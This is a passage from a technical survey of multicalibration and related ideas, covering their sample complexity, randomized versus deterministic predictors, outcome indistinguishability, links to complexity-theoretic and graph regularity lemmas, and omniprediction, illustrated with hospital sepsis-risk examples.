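| Gupta and colleagues, 2021 | ε⁻⁴ | 16 times | Randomized |
| LSBoost, 2023 | ε⁻¹⁰ | 1,024 times | Deterministic |
| Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2025 | ε⁻³ | 8 times | Randomized |

LSBoost's figure is high partly because its guarantee bounds the average squared gap, which must be at most ε² to ensure an ECE of ε.

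The improvement from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³ came from a tighter bound on the error in each bucket of predictions. Suppose an algorithm sorts its forecasts for a million patients into 100 buckets. Gupta and colleagues' guarantee allows each bucket a total error of about the square root of a million, or 1,000. This adds up to 100,000 across all the buckets, or 10 percent of the number of patients. The 2025 algorithm limits each bucket's error to about the square root of the number of forecasts in it. If each bucket gets 10,000 patients, the limit is 100 per bucket and 10,000 in total, or 1 percent.

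Shabat, Cohen and Mansour's 2020 uniform-convergence bounds don't belong in the table, because they would hold even if every predictor in their fixed class had a large error.

### Turning an online forecaster into a batch predictor

Both randomized entries in the table began as online algorithms. To use one in the batch setting, we feed it the T records in the sample as if they were T rounds. Before each record arrives, the algorithm has a rule that gives every possible patient a probability distribution over forecasts. We save all T rules. For a new patient, the final predictor picks one rule at random and draws a forecast from the distribution it gives that patient.

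This works because each rule is fixed before the algorithm sees the record that tests it. That avoids the danger in reusing a sample, where a record may be used to check a correction that was chosen using it. The error on a new record may be larger or smaller than the rule's expected error in the population, but the difference averages zero given everything that came before. Over T rounds, these differences mostly cancel. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that, with K forecast values, they add at most a constant times √((K + log|C|)/T) to the multicalibration error. The best K is about T^(1/3), which makes the added error about T^(−1/3), the same size as the online error.

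The predictor has to pick a rule separately for each patient, because the errors of different rounds may cancel only when combined, and any one rule could be badly calibrated. In many other learning problems, one can choose a single round at random and use its rule for everyone.

### What an adversary adds

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* shows that no online algorithm can guarantee a total error below about T^(2/3) over T rounds, or an average of T^(−1/3) per round. Reaching an average error of ε against an adversary therefore takes about ε⁻³ rounds, which is the same, up to logarithmic factors, as the number of independent samples needed in the batch setting.

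Plain calibration, by contrast, takes ε⁻² samples in the batch setting but more than that online, and nobody knows the exact online rate. Foster and Vohra's bound of T^(2/3) on the total error stood for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent by a tiny, unspecified amount in 2025. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit improvement, T^0.66294. The best lower bound is T^0.54389. These bounds mean that plain online calibration takes between ε^−2.19 and ε^−2.97 rounds. The 2025 proof relied on the minimax theorem and gave no efficient algorithm, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) supplies one.

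A forecaster can get plain calibration error below the T^(2/3) rate by sometimes slightly misreporting the true chance. Suppose it has rained on fewer than half of the days with a forecast of 0.50. On a day when the true chance of rain is 0.52, the forecaster can announce 0.50, and the extra chance of rain helps cancel the earlier error. The lower bound for multicalibration uses groups that make this strategy ineffective.

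In the hard sequence, the features give the true chance x, which runs through a grid of about T^(1/3) values. An honest forecaster predicts x every time. Each value comes up about T^(2/3) times, so chance alone makes the outcomes miss their expected total by about T^(1/3) at each value, and these misses add up to about T^(2/3). The three groups are the rounds in which the forecast is well above x, well below x, or close to x. In each of the first two groups, the expected errors all have the same sign, so they can't cancel. In the third, the forecasts for different values of x don't overlap, and adjusting them slightly isn't enough to remove the noise. Whatever the forecaster does, one of the groups has an error of order T^(2/3).

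These groups depend on the forecast, which the 2017 definition doesn't allow. The same bound holds up to logarithmic factors with groups that depend only on the features, but the proof needs about log³ T groups. A fixed number of such groups can't separate the two problems, because the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for every combination of group memberships.

### Does the predictor have to be random?

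A randomized predictor can, by chance, give two patients with identical records different risk estimates. That is awkward for a method meant to make predictions trustworthy, and it makes the predictor harder to audit. But the best deterministic predictors needed about ε⁻⁶ samples. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, explain why one can't simply make all the random choices in advance.

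Their example has two equally common types of patient. Type A always has outcome 0, and type B always has outcome 1. A randomized predictor gives type A the forecast 1/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise 2/3. It gives type B the forecast 2/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise 1/3. Among patients who receive the forecast 1/3, one third are type B, so the average outcome is 1/3. Among those who receive 2/3, two thirds are type B, so the average outcome is 2/3. The ECE is therefore zero.

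If each type must always get the same one of these two forecasts, there are four possibilities:

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Good deterministic predictors exist for this population, such as one that predicts 0 for A and 1 for B, but they use values that the randomized predictor never outputs.

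The problem arises because each type is so common. If no two patients had the same features, fixing the coin flips in advance would make no noticeable difference, since the flips would average out over many patients. If a type is very common, the learner can estimate its true probability directly. An obvious plan is to estimate the probabilities of the common types and fix the coin flips for the rest.

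This plan fails for types that are too rare to estimate but too common to round. Suppose ε = 0.01 and there are a million samples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, estimating a type's probability to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 patients of that type, so the type must make up at least 1 in 100 patients. Fixing the flips is safe only for types that make up at most about 1 in a million, because the flips must average out for every group and every pattern of signs over the forecast values. Closing the gap between these limits would take about ε⁻⁵ samples.

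Noarov and Roth use the available data on each type, even when there is too little for a good estimate. They use part of the sample to compute a confidence interval for each type, which is narrow for types that appear often and runs from 0 to 1 for those that appear at most once. An online algorithm then learns a randomized predictor that may predict only values in or next to a patient's interval. The minimax argument still works under this restriction because it needs only that the honest forecast be available, and the interval contains it. Finally, they fix the predictor's coin flips to make it deterministic. In the two-type example, 500 patients of each type give 95 percent intervals of about 0 to 0.06 for A and 0.94 to 1 for B, so the forecasts 1/3 and 2/3 are no longer allowed.

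To see why this covers the middle range, suppose there are 1,000 types, each with a share of 1/1,000. Fixing a type's flip changes the error by up to its share times the width of its interval, and the squares of these changes have to add up to about ε³, or 0.000001. If every interval ran from 0 to 1, the sum would be 1,000 × (1/1,000)² = 0.001. In a million samples each type appears 1,000 times, so its interval has a width of about 1/√1,000. This divides the sum by 1,000, which is just enough. The sum stays about the same for any mixture of types, because the square of the width is inversely proportional to the type's share.

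Patients whose exact features never appeared in the sample need a fixed forecast too. Noarov and Roth sort another part of the sample and assign one random number to all unseen patients who fall between the same two neighbors. The result is an ordinary function of the features. It needs about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^3}+\frac{\log|C|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, again without constants and some logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.01 and the 77,520 groups defined by four of 20 features, the first term is a million and the second about 113,000, so the number of groups has little effect. This assumes that the learner can go through the groups individually, which avoids the extra samples that access through an ERM oracle can require.

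### How much depends on the ECE

Before the staircase argument, the only lower bound above ε⁻² came from *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025). It shows that a deterministic predictor needs at least about ε^(−5/2) samples to have both an ECE and a multiaccuracy error of at most ε. This holds even when the feature is a single number x and the only multiaccuracy test weights the errors by x.

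A low ECE favors predictors with few distinct values, because checking that people with a forecast of 0.3 have an average outcome of 0.3 takes many people with exactly that forecast. But multiaccuracy favors many values, because the predictions must capture how the outcome varies with x. The bound applies to calibrated multiaccuracy, and therefore also to multicalibration, which is stronger. Gibbs and Tibshirani also gave a randomized method for calibrated multiaccuracy that needs about ε⁻³ samples when the class of tests is not too large, which left a gap between the two rates.

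Both this bound and the ε⁻³ rate depend on measuring calibration by the ECE. Noarov and Roth prove that a deterministic predictor can pass any finite list of tests to within ε using about ε⁻² samples times the logarithm of the number of tests. Each test is a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the features and the forecast. Bounding the ECE requires a test for every pattern of plus and minus signs over the forecast values, so 100 values require 2¹⁰⁰ tests. In general, the logarithm of the number of tests is about 1/ε, which raises the number of samples from about ε⁻² to about ε⁻³.

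A less strict measure takes everyone whose forecast is below some cutoff and compares their average forecast with their average outcome. With 100 cutoffs and 77,520 groups, there are about 7.8 million such tests. The natural logarithm of that number is 16, compared with 81 for the ECE on the same groups. Under the less strict measure, calibration within every group takes about ε⁻² samples, as does calibrated multiaccuracy. This is also why a predictor meant for many different decisions can need less data than a multicalibrated one. There is a similar drop in online forecasting, where the total error can be kept to about √T when calibration is measured in a smoothed way. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) addresses whether any forecaster can do better.

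The saving comes from letting errors at neighboring forecasts cancel. Suppose a predictor uses 50 values between 0.25 and 0.75 equally often, and the average outcome is alternately 0.1 above and 0.1 below the forecast. Its ECE is 0.1, but its error below any cutoff is at most 0.002. If a doctor treats everyone above a cutoff, the treated patients will develop sepsis almost exactly as often as predicted. But among patients who are told "51 percent", the share who fall ill will differ from the forecast by 10 points.

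## In what sense is a multicalibrated predictor indistinguishable from the truth?

Another way to test a predictor is to generate outcomes from it and see whether anyone can tell them from real ones. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a definition. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are two versions of it that differ only in what the checker is allowed to see.

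### Real patients with simulated outcomes

Suppose a medical board audits a program that predicts whether cancer patients will survive for five years. The board receives the files of real patients, each with an outcome. Either all the outcomes are real, or someone has simulated them by flipping a coin for each patient that comes up 1 with probability p(X). Call the simulated outcome Ỹ. A test A takes a file and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a family of tests, up to ε, if every A in the family satisfies

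$$\big|\Pr[A(X,Y)=1]-\Pr[A(X,\tilde Y)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the test's advantage. The true conditional probability p* passes every such test, because outcomes simulated with p* have the same distribution as real ones.

Predictors other than p* can also pass the tests. Suppose p* is 1 for half the patients and 0 for the other half, and no feasible computation on the features can separate the two groups. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone is wrong by 1/2 for every patient, yet no feasible test can tell outcomes drawn from it by fair coin flips from the real ones. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can therefore produce an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection would reveal.

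A real board would look at many files together. A test on m files has at most m times the advantage of the best single-file test in the family, provided that the family includes every test we get by fixing the other m − 1 files. This is because we can replace the real outcomes with simulated ones one file at a time, and each replacement changes the chance that the test returns 1 by at most the single-file advantage. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) uses this argument. If the single-file advantage is at most 0.0001, a board that examines 100 files has an advantage of at most 0.01.

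### What the board may see

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to the predictor.

| Access | What the test can use besides the features and the outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Sample | The prediction for the same person |
| Oracle | Predictions for any people it asks about, including people outside the sample |
| Code | The predictor's full program |

With no access, outcome indistinguishability amounts to multiaccuracy. The outcome is 0 or 1, so A(x, y) = A(x, 0) + y·(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)). For a person with features X, the average of Ỹ is p(X), and therefore

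$$\mathbb{E}[A(X,Y)]-\mathbb{E}[A(X,\tilde Y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[c(X)\,(Y-p(X))\big],\qquad c(x)=A(x,1)-A(x,0).$$

The right side is the multiaccuracy error on c. Conversely, each group in C defines a test that returns 1 for members with outcome 1, and its advantage is the size of the multiaccuracy error on the group.

When the test also receives the prediction v, the same algebra gives a weight c(x, v) that can depend on both. Take a group c and choose a sign h(v), either 1 or −1, for each predicted value. Let the test return 1 for members with outcome 1 where h(v) = 1, and for members with outcome 0 where h(v) = −1. Its advantage is the size of

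$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(X)\,h(p(X))\,(Y-p(X))\big].$$

The signs that maximize the advantage keep the errors from canceling, as in the formula for the ECE, so the largest advantage over all groups and signs equals the multicalibration error.

The earlier predictor for two equal groups, A and B, shows the difference. It gave 0.3 to half of each group and 0.7 to the other half, but the average outcomes for those two halves of A were 0.4 and 0.6. A board that knows only each person's group and outcome can't tell the real data from the simulated data, because half of A has outcome 1 in both. A board that also knows the predictions can count the members of A who received 0.3 and had outcome 1, or received 0.7 and had outcome 0. They make up 20 percent of the population in the real data and 15 percent in the simulated data. This gives the board an advantage of 0.05, equal to the multicalibration error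 we found before.

The family of tests can also be chosen to suit a purpose. Loss outcome indistinguishability uses only tests built from loss functions. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy.

### Why stronger access is expensive

With oracle access, the board can ask how the program treats patients similar to those in the sample. The correction algorithm still works, even though the predictor isn't finished while it runs, because Dwork and colleagues let the tests query the current version. If some test has an advantage above ε, it provides a correction that moves the predictor closer to p*, and there can be only O(1/ε²) such corrections.

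However, the predictor can become very large. With no access or sample access, each correction adds about one copy of a test, so tests of size s lead to a predictor of size O(s/ε²). A test that makes q queries has to include q copies of the current predictor, so each correction multiplies the size by about q. The final size can reach

$$s\cdot q^{\,O(1/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

If each test makes ten queries, five corrections can make the predictor 100,000 times larger. With code access, the tests may also grow with the length of the program they read. If their size is polynomial in that length and in the number of features d, the bound on the predictor's size is d raised to the power 2^(O(1/ε²)). None of these bounds depends on the complexity of p*.

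Some of this growth is probably unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues construct a population with several parts. A different function determines the outcomes in each part, and each function is harder to compute than the one before. A test can check outcomes in the second part with little computation by querying the predictor about people in the first part and combining the answers. It can check the third part by querying the predictor about the second, and so on. To pass all these tests, the predictor has to compute even the hardest function correctly for most people.

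Their example is counting k-cliques, which are sets of k points in a network that are all linked to each other. They assume that this takes at least d^(αk) time in a network of d points, for some constant α > 0. The predictor must then take nearly d^(αk) steps to pass tests that run in about d³ time and make about d queries, even if the tests are permitted an advantage of 1/(100k). For large k, the predictor has to be far slower than any of the tests.

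Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of the risk scores used in courts should at least be able to query the scoring program, since a list of past predictions allows only much weaker tests. Their proof concerns an artificial population, so we can't infer from it how much more an auditor would find in actual court data. But it shows that query access can let an auditor run much stronger tests with the same computing power.

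### An older theorem inside the proof

For tests without access to the predictor, complexity theorists had the main result eight years before the first paper on multicalibration. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, boosting, and efficiently simulating every high-entropy distribution*, proved what researchers now call the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. Let g be any function with values between 0 and 1, however complicated, and let C be any class of functions. Then there is a simple function h such that

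$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(X)\,(g(X)-h(X))\,]\,\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } c\in C.$$

If g is p*, this is multiaccuracy. The function h is simple because it has the form

$$h(x)=\big[\,\varepsilon\,(c_1(x)+\dots+c_k(x))\,\big]_0^1,$$

where each c_i is a function in C or its negative, k is O(1/ε²), and the brackets mean that we replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. If C contains all tests of size s, then h has size O(s/ε²). So for a fixed ε, every function looks to these tests like one that is larger than the tests by only a constant factor.

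An h smaller than the tests would be even better, but counterexamples by Trevisan and colleagues seem to rule it out. An earlier version of Dwork and Tankala's work, *Supersimulators* (2025), describes one, which fixes a size for h and then picks g at random from a family of slightly more complex functions. With high probability, no function of the chosen size has a noticeable correlation with g. A test that computes g(x) and compares it with the outcome will therefore distinguish every h of that size from the truth.

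In this counterexample, g depends on the size allowed for h. Dwork and Tankala instead fix g first and let the size depend on it. They show that for every g on n yes-or-no inputs, every k and every ε, there is a size s and an h of size at most s that no test of size up to s^k can distinguish from g by more than ε. They call h a supersimulator. One exists because we can start with a small h and, whenever a much larger test can tell it from g, use that test to correct it. Each correction makes h larger, but as with the earlier corrections, there can be only O(1/ε²) of them. *Supersimulators* points out that similar reasoning explains why large neural networks are multicalibrated at all but a limited number of unlucky sizes.

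The result was already implicit in the 2020 theorem on code access, since a test that reads the whole program must be larger than the program. The size s is at most n^(k^(O(1/ε²))) for any g. Dwork and Tankala put this limit at n to the power 10³⁰⁰ for k = 100 and ε = 0.1, so the theorem is useful in proofs, not for building predictors. They use it to describe which properties of an unknown yes-or-no function a small circuit can test from a few labeled examples. These are roughly the properties that depend only on the function's averages over the pieces of some easily computed partition.

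### One coin for each level set

The function h in the regularity lemma may use a different coin for every person. Multicalibration adds that everyone in the same level set has the same coin and that, within the level set, no function in C can detect a difference between this coin and the truth. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan put this in the language of complexity theory in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*. For any g, there is a partition of the population into O(1/ε) pieces such that every piece P with at least a share γ of the population satisfies

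$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(X)\,(g(X)-v_P)\mid X\in P\,]\,\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } c\in C,$$

where v_P is the average of g in P. Finding the piece to which a person belongs takes O(1/ε²) evaluations of functions in C, plus a circuit of size O(log(N/ε)/(ε⁴γ)), where N is the number of possible people. The pieces smaller than γ hold at most a share O(γ/ε) of the population, which is negligible if γ is much smaller than ε.

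This condition means that people with different outcomes look alike. Within a piece whose average outcome is v,

$$\mathbb{E}[c(X)(Y-v)]=v(1-v)\big(\mathbb{E}[c(X)\mid Y=1]-\mathbb{E}[c(X)\mid Y=0]\big).$$

The left side is at most ε in absolute value, so the average of c among people with outcome 1 differs from its average among people with outcome 0 by at most ε/(v(1 − v)). In a level set at v = 0.2 with ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.06. If 30 percent of the patients there who develop sepsis are over 65, then between 24 and 36 percent of those who don't develop it are also over 65.

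An application to number theory relies on this similarity. *Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets* (Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues, 2008) studies a theorem of Green, Tao and Ziegler. If a set D makes up a substantial share of a random-looking set, the theorem provides a stand-in for D that makes up a substantial share of the whole domain and that simple tests can't distinguish from D. Green and Tao used such a theorem to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long sequences of equally spaced numbers.

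We can get the stand-in from multicalibration by mixing elements of D with random elements of the domain and setting the outcome to 1 for those that came from D. Within each level set of the predictor, elements from the two sources look alike, so the random ones can replace those from D. Reingold and colleagues had built a similar partition by repeated splitting, but its complexity was exponential in 1/ε. Multicalibration algorithms also merge pieces with similar averages, which makes the complexity polynomial.

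### From mildly hard to very hard

A yes-or-no function g is δ-hard for a class if every function in the class gets g wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs. Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma, from 1995, shows that some inputs are hard for all the functions at once, even though different functions could fail on different inputs. In the improved form that Holenstein proved in 2005, if g is δ-hard for every function that can be built from a number of members of C polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, then there is a set containing at least a fraction 2δ of all inputs on which no function in C agrees with g on more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of the set.

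For example, if every such function is wrong at least 5 percent of the time, then some tenth of the inputs is almost as unpredictable to C as a coin flip. We can't guarantee a larger set, because guessing at random on a tenth of the inputs already produces errors on 5 percent of all inputs. Impagliazzo's original proof guaranteed only a fraction δ of the inputs, and so did the proof that Trevisan and colleagues based on the regularity lemma.

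Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan find a hardcore set inside every level set that isn't too small. Suppose the features determine the outcome, but in a way too complicated for C. Let b be the share of the rarer outcome in a level set. Take everyone with the rarer outcome and an equal number of people, chosen at random, with the other outcome. Together they make up a fraction 2b of the level set. Half of them have outcome 1, and the two halves look alike to every function in C, so no function in C can guess their outcomes correctly more often than

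$$\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{2b(1-b)}.$$

In a level set at 0.2, the hardcore set contains 40 percent of the people, and with ε = 0.01 no function in C correctly predicts the outcomes of more than 53.1 percent of the hardcore set. Strictly, the proof assigns weights to people instead of choosing some of them. Choosing people at random according to these weights works nearly as well if the population is large enough compared with the logarithm of the number of functions in C.

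This version doesn't assume that g is hard. If g is easy, nearly everyone in each level set has the same outcome, so b is close to zero and the hardcore sets are tiny. If g is δ-hard, we can recover the original lemma by combining the hardcore sets, as in this example with three level sets.

| Predicted value | Share of population | Share with the rarer outcome (b) | Hardcore share of the level set (2b) | Hardcore share of the population |
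|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 8% |

The combined hardcore set contains 36 percent of the population. A simple rule that guesses the more common outcome in each person's level set is wrong for 5 + 9 + 4 = 18 percent of people. The combined set is always twice as large as the group the rule gets wrong. Since g is δ-hard, the rule must be wrong for at least a fraction δ of the population, so the combined set contains at least a fraction 2δ.

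Multicalibration isn't necessary if the only goal is a hardcore set of optimal size. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta and colleagues get a single hardcore set of nearly the same size from overall calibration and a version of multiaccuracy that weights errors by one fixed function of the prediction. Achieving both takes about as much computation as ordinary multiaccuracy. Multicalibration also gives a separate hardcore set in each large level set, for any g.

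### A graph as a prediction problem

The regularity lemma is named after Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a theorem about graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) and links (edges). Szemerédi's lemma shows that the vertices of any large graph can be divided into a limited number of parts so that the edges between most pairs of parts look random. Dwork, Lee, Lin and Tankala connect such theorems to multicalibration in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*.

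Suppose the graph records who knows whom among 2,000 people, 1,000 in each of two towns. The "individual" is now a pair of people, and the outcome is 1 if they know each other. A group consists of all pairs with one person in a set S and the other in a set T. The predictor uses only which town each person lives in. If half of the pairs within each town know each other and a tenth of the pairs from different towns do, it predicts 0.5 for any pair from the same town and 0.1 for any pair from different towns.

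Let S be any 500 people from the first town and T any 400 from the second. They form 200,000 pairs, so the predictor implies 20,000 acquaintances. Multiaccuracy on all such groups requires the true number to be close to the prediction for every choice of S and T, including sets that combine people from both towns. This is the weak regularity condition of Frieze and Kannan, which allows an error of ε times the square of the number of vertices. With ε = 0.001, the allowed error is 4,000, so the true number in this example must be between 16,000 and 24,000. Two sets of 50 people form only 2,500 pairs, which is less than the allowed error, so the condition guarantees nothing about them.

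Stronger conditions on the predictor correspond to stronger kinds of regularity.

| Condition on the predictor | Condition on the graph | How the errors add up |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | Frieze–Kannan regularity | Errors at different pairs of parts can cancel |
| Multicalibration | Intermediate regularity | Errors can't cancel, but S and T are the same for all pairs of parts |
| Strict multicalibration | Szemerédi regularity | Errors can't cancel, and each pair of parts has its own worst S and T |

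Dwork and colleagues found intermediate regularity by asking what multicalibration would mean for a graph. It seems to have been new to graph theory, and they prove that it lies strictly between the two older conditions.

The difference between multicalibration and its strict version matters much more for graphs than for ordinary predictors. Rounding the predictions of an ordinary multicalibrated predictor can make it strictly multicalibrated, although its error may become much larger. Rounding merges level sets, but in a graph each level set has to consist of all the pairs between two parts, and merging usually destroys this structure. The number of parts in Szemerédi's lemma doesn't depend on the size of the graph, but the bound on it is a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height grows polynomially in 1/ε.

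## Can one predictor serve many different decisions?

Two hospitals use the same sepsis risk score to decide which patients to treat early. The first counts a missed case as four times as bad as a needless treatment. The second is short of beds and counts it as slightly less than twice as bad. If we scale each hospital's weights for these two errors to add up to 1, the first gives a needless treatment a weight of 0.2 and a missed case 0.8, and the second gives them 0.35 and 0.65. As in the umbrella example, each hospital should treat a patient once the true probability of sepsis reaches its weight for a needless treatment.

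A loss function ℓ(y, t) describes such costs in general by giving the loss from taking action t when the outcome is y. The function k_ℓ(q) gives the action with the lowest expected loss when the probability of the outcome is q. For the two hospitals, k_ℓ compares q with a threshold. If the score were p*, each hospital could apply its own threshold, and no rule based on the same features would do better.

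Nobody has p*, and the usual practice in machine learning is to train a separate model for each loss. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where a model trained for one decision is of limited use for another. The true risk is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements. The first hospital should treat patients whose x₂ is at most 4 times x₁, and the second should treat those whose x₂ is at most about 1.9 times x₁. The boundaries of both rules are straight lines, but with different slopes. Recalibrating a linear score built for one hospital doesn't produce the other's rule, because patients with the same score can fall on different sides of the other hospital's boundary. Retraining also requires going back to the data whenever costs change or a new treatment appears.

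Gopalan and colleagues therefore proposed training a single predictor that works for a whole family of losses. Let C now be a class of rules, each of which assigns an action to every patient. A predictor p is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and the class C, up to ε, if every loss ℓ in the family satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,k_\ell(p(X)))]\le \min_{c\in C}\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,c(X))]+\varepsilon.$$

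The best rule on the right-hand side may differ for each loss, but p must stay the same. Each user adjusts the predictions with k_ℓ, which requires no data.

### From multicalibration to omniprediction

The main theorem in *Omnipredictors* covers losses that are convex in the action and change by at most B when the action changes by 1. The squared, absolute and logistic losses all qualify, and so do the two hospitals' costs if we treat the action as a number between 0 and 1. If p is exactly calibrated and has a multicalibration error of α on C, it is an omnipredictor for these losses, up to 2αB. With α = 0.01 and B = 1, no rule in C can beat p by more than 0.02 on any of these losses.

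The original proof handles each level set separately. Within a level set at v, any rule c in C has nearly the same average, m, among patients who develop sepsis as among those who don't. Because the loss is convex, replacing c with its average among patients with the same outcome can't raise the expected loss, so c is hardly better than taking the action m for everyone in the level set. The best single action for everyone there is k_ℓ(v), which is the action a user of p takes.

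The guarantee extends to weighted sums of rules in C, with an error proportional to the total size of the weights. It doesn't extend to non-convex losses. Gopalan and colleagues give a counterexample with three independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of patients, and an outcome that is 1 when the number of features present is even. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated on all weighted sums of the features. A doctor who treats everyone with at least two features makes the right decision for 75 percent of patients, while any action based on the constant prediction is right for half. The doctor's rule compares a weighted sum with a cutoff, and the jump at the cutoff makes the loss non-convex as a function of the sum. Adding the doctor's yes-or-no rule itself to C removes the problem.

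### A shorter proof with simulated outcomes

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a more direct argument, which uses outcomes Ỹ simulated with the predictor's own probabilities. For any rule c,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,k_\ell(p(X)))]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde Y,k_\ell(p(X)))]\le\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde Y,c(X))]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,c(X))].$$

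The inequality in the middle needs no assumption about p. In the simulated world p gives the true probabilities, so k_ℓ(p(X)) is the best possible action for every patient. The other two steps replace real outcomes with simulated ones and back again. To see what they require, let Δ(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t), the difference that the outcome makes to the loss from action t. For any rule a(X) that assigns actions,

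$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,a(X))]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde Y,a(X))]=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(a(X))\,(Y-p(X))\big].$$

In the first step, the action depends only on the prediction, so Δ is a weight on predicted values. If Δ stays between −1 and 1, the difference is at most the ECE, which is small for a calibrated predictor. In the last step, the action is c(X), and the difference is the multiaccuracy error on the function Δ(c(X)). Neither step requires conditioning on group membership and the prediction together, the requirement that makes multicalibration hard to achieve.

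The last step requires multiaccuracy on Δ(c(X)), which may be more complicated than c. For the hospitals it isn't, because c takes only the values 0 and 1, so Δ(c(X)) is a constant plus a multiple of c(X). In that case, calibrated multiaccuracy on C is enough for any bounded loss, convex or not. It is also enough for generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, because their losses have the form g(t) − yt, which makes Δ(t) equal to −t. If C contains rules with many possible actions and the losses are arbitrary, p has to be multiaccurate on every function of each rule's output, which can be much harder to achieve.

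We can check the chain on the earlier predictor, which gave 0.3 to half of each of two equal groups, A and B, and 0.7 to the other half. The average outcomes in these halves were 0.4 and 0.6 in A, and 0.2 and 0.8 in B. This predictor is calibrated and multiaccurate, but not multicalibrated.

| Rule | Loss at the first hospital | Loss at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the hospital's threshold to p | 0.100 | 0.150 |
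| Treat everyone | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Treat only A, or only B | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Treat no one | 0.400 | 0.325 |

Every number in the table would be the same if the outcomes were simulated. The first hospital treats everyone because both predictions exceed 0.2, and the second treats only patients with a prediction of 0.7. Neither hospital could do better with a rule that uses only group membership.

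Replacing multicalibration with calibrated multiaccuracy also saves computation. Gopalan and colleagues alternate between correcting group averages and recalibrating, and both steps lower the squared error. If the weak agnostic learner returns functions with a correlation of at least σ, the procedure calls it O(1/σ²) times, about as often as for multiaccuracy alone. The multicalibration algorithm in *Omnipredictors* uses O(1/(α²σ⁴)) calls. With α and σ both 0.1, these bounds are 100 and one million, ignoring constants. In preliminary experiments, a single predictor of this kind was always competitive with the best linear model trained for each loss, and sometimes better.

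### Rules that combine the score with other information

Suppose a doctor at the second hospital sees both the score and the patient's group. She treats everyone with a score of 0.7, and also the members of A with a score of 0.3, whose true risk is 0.4. Her loss is 0.1375, lower than the 0.15 from applying the threshold to p. The last step of the chain fails because her rule has a loss of 0.1625 under simulated outcomes. In the simulation, only 30 percent of the extra patients she treats develop sepsis, so treating them raises her loss. Multiaccuracy on A and B doesn't cover a rule that depends on both the score and the group.

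Swap omniprediction rules out such improvements. It lets the competitor choose a different rule from C, and even a different loss, for each predicted value. Here the doctor uses "treat only A" for patients at 0.3 and "treat everyone" for those at 0.7. Gopalan and colleagues proved in 2023 that swap omniprediction is equivalent to swap multicalibration, with suitable choices of losses and error levels. Swap multicalibration is necessary even if the competitor must use the same simple loss throughout and can vary only the rule. So if people will combine a score with what they know about a patient, the original fairness condition is the right one to require, at least for the groups they can recognize.

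### Is a fairness condition necessary?

Casacuberta and colleagues showed in October 2026 that an ordinary omnipredictor need not satisfy even a weaker condition of the same kind as multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy. It can get the overall average wrong by 1/4. The equivalence had left this question open, and almost all known constructions went through one of those two conditions, which suggested that some such condition might be necessary.

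Their argument starts with an omnipredictor p and a second predictor r whose value for every patient lies between p(x) and the true probability p*(x). They show that r is an omnipredictor too. For a hospital with threshold τ, replacing p(x) with r(x) changes the decision about a patient only if τ lies between p(x) and r(x). In that case r(x) is on the same side of τ as p*(x), so the new decision is the right one for the patient's true probability. The replacement therefore never raises the hospital's expected loss.

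The same is true of every other loss. If a user takes the best action for each prediction, their loss as a function of the prediction is proper, meaning its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Gibbs and Tibshirani use an older result that every proper loss is a weighted mixture of threshold decisions with different values of τ. Moving the prediction towards p* never hurts any of these decisions, so it never hurts their mixture. Casacuberta and colleagues prove the same fact with concave functions.

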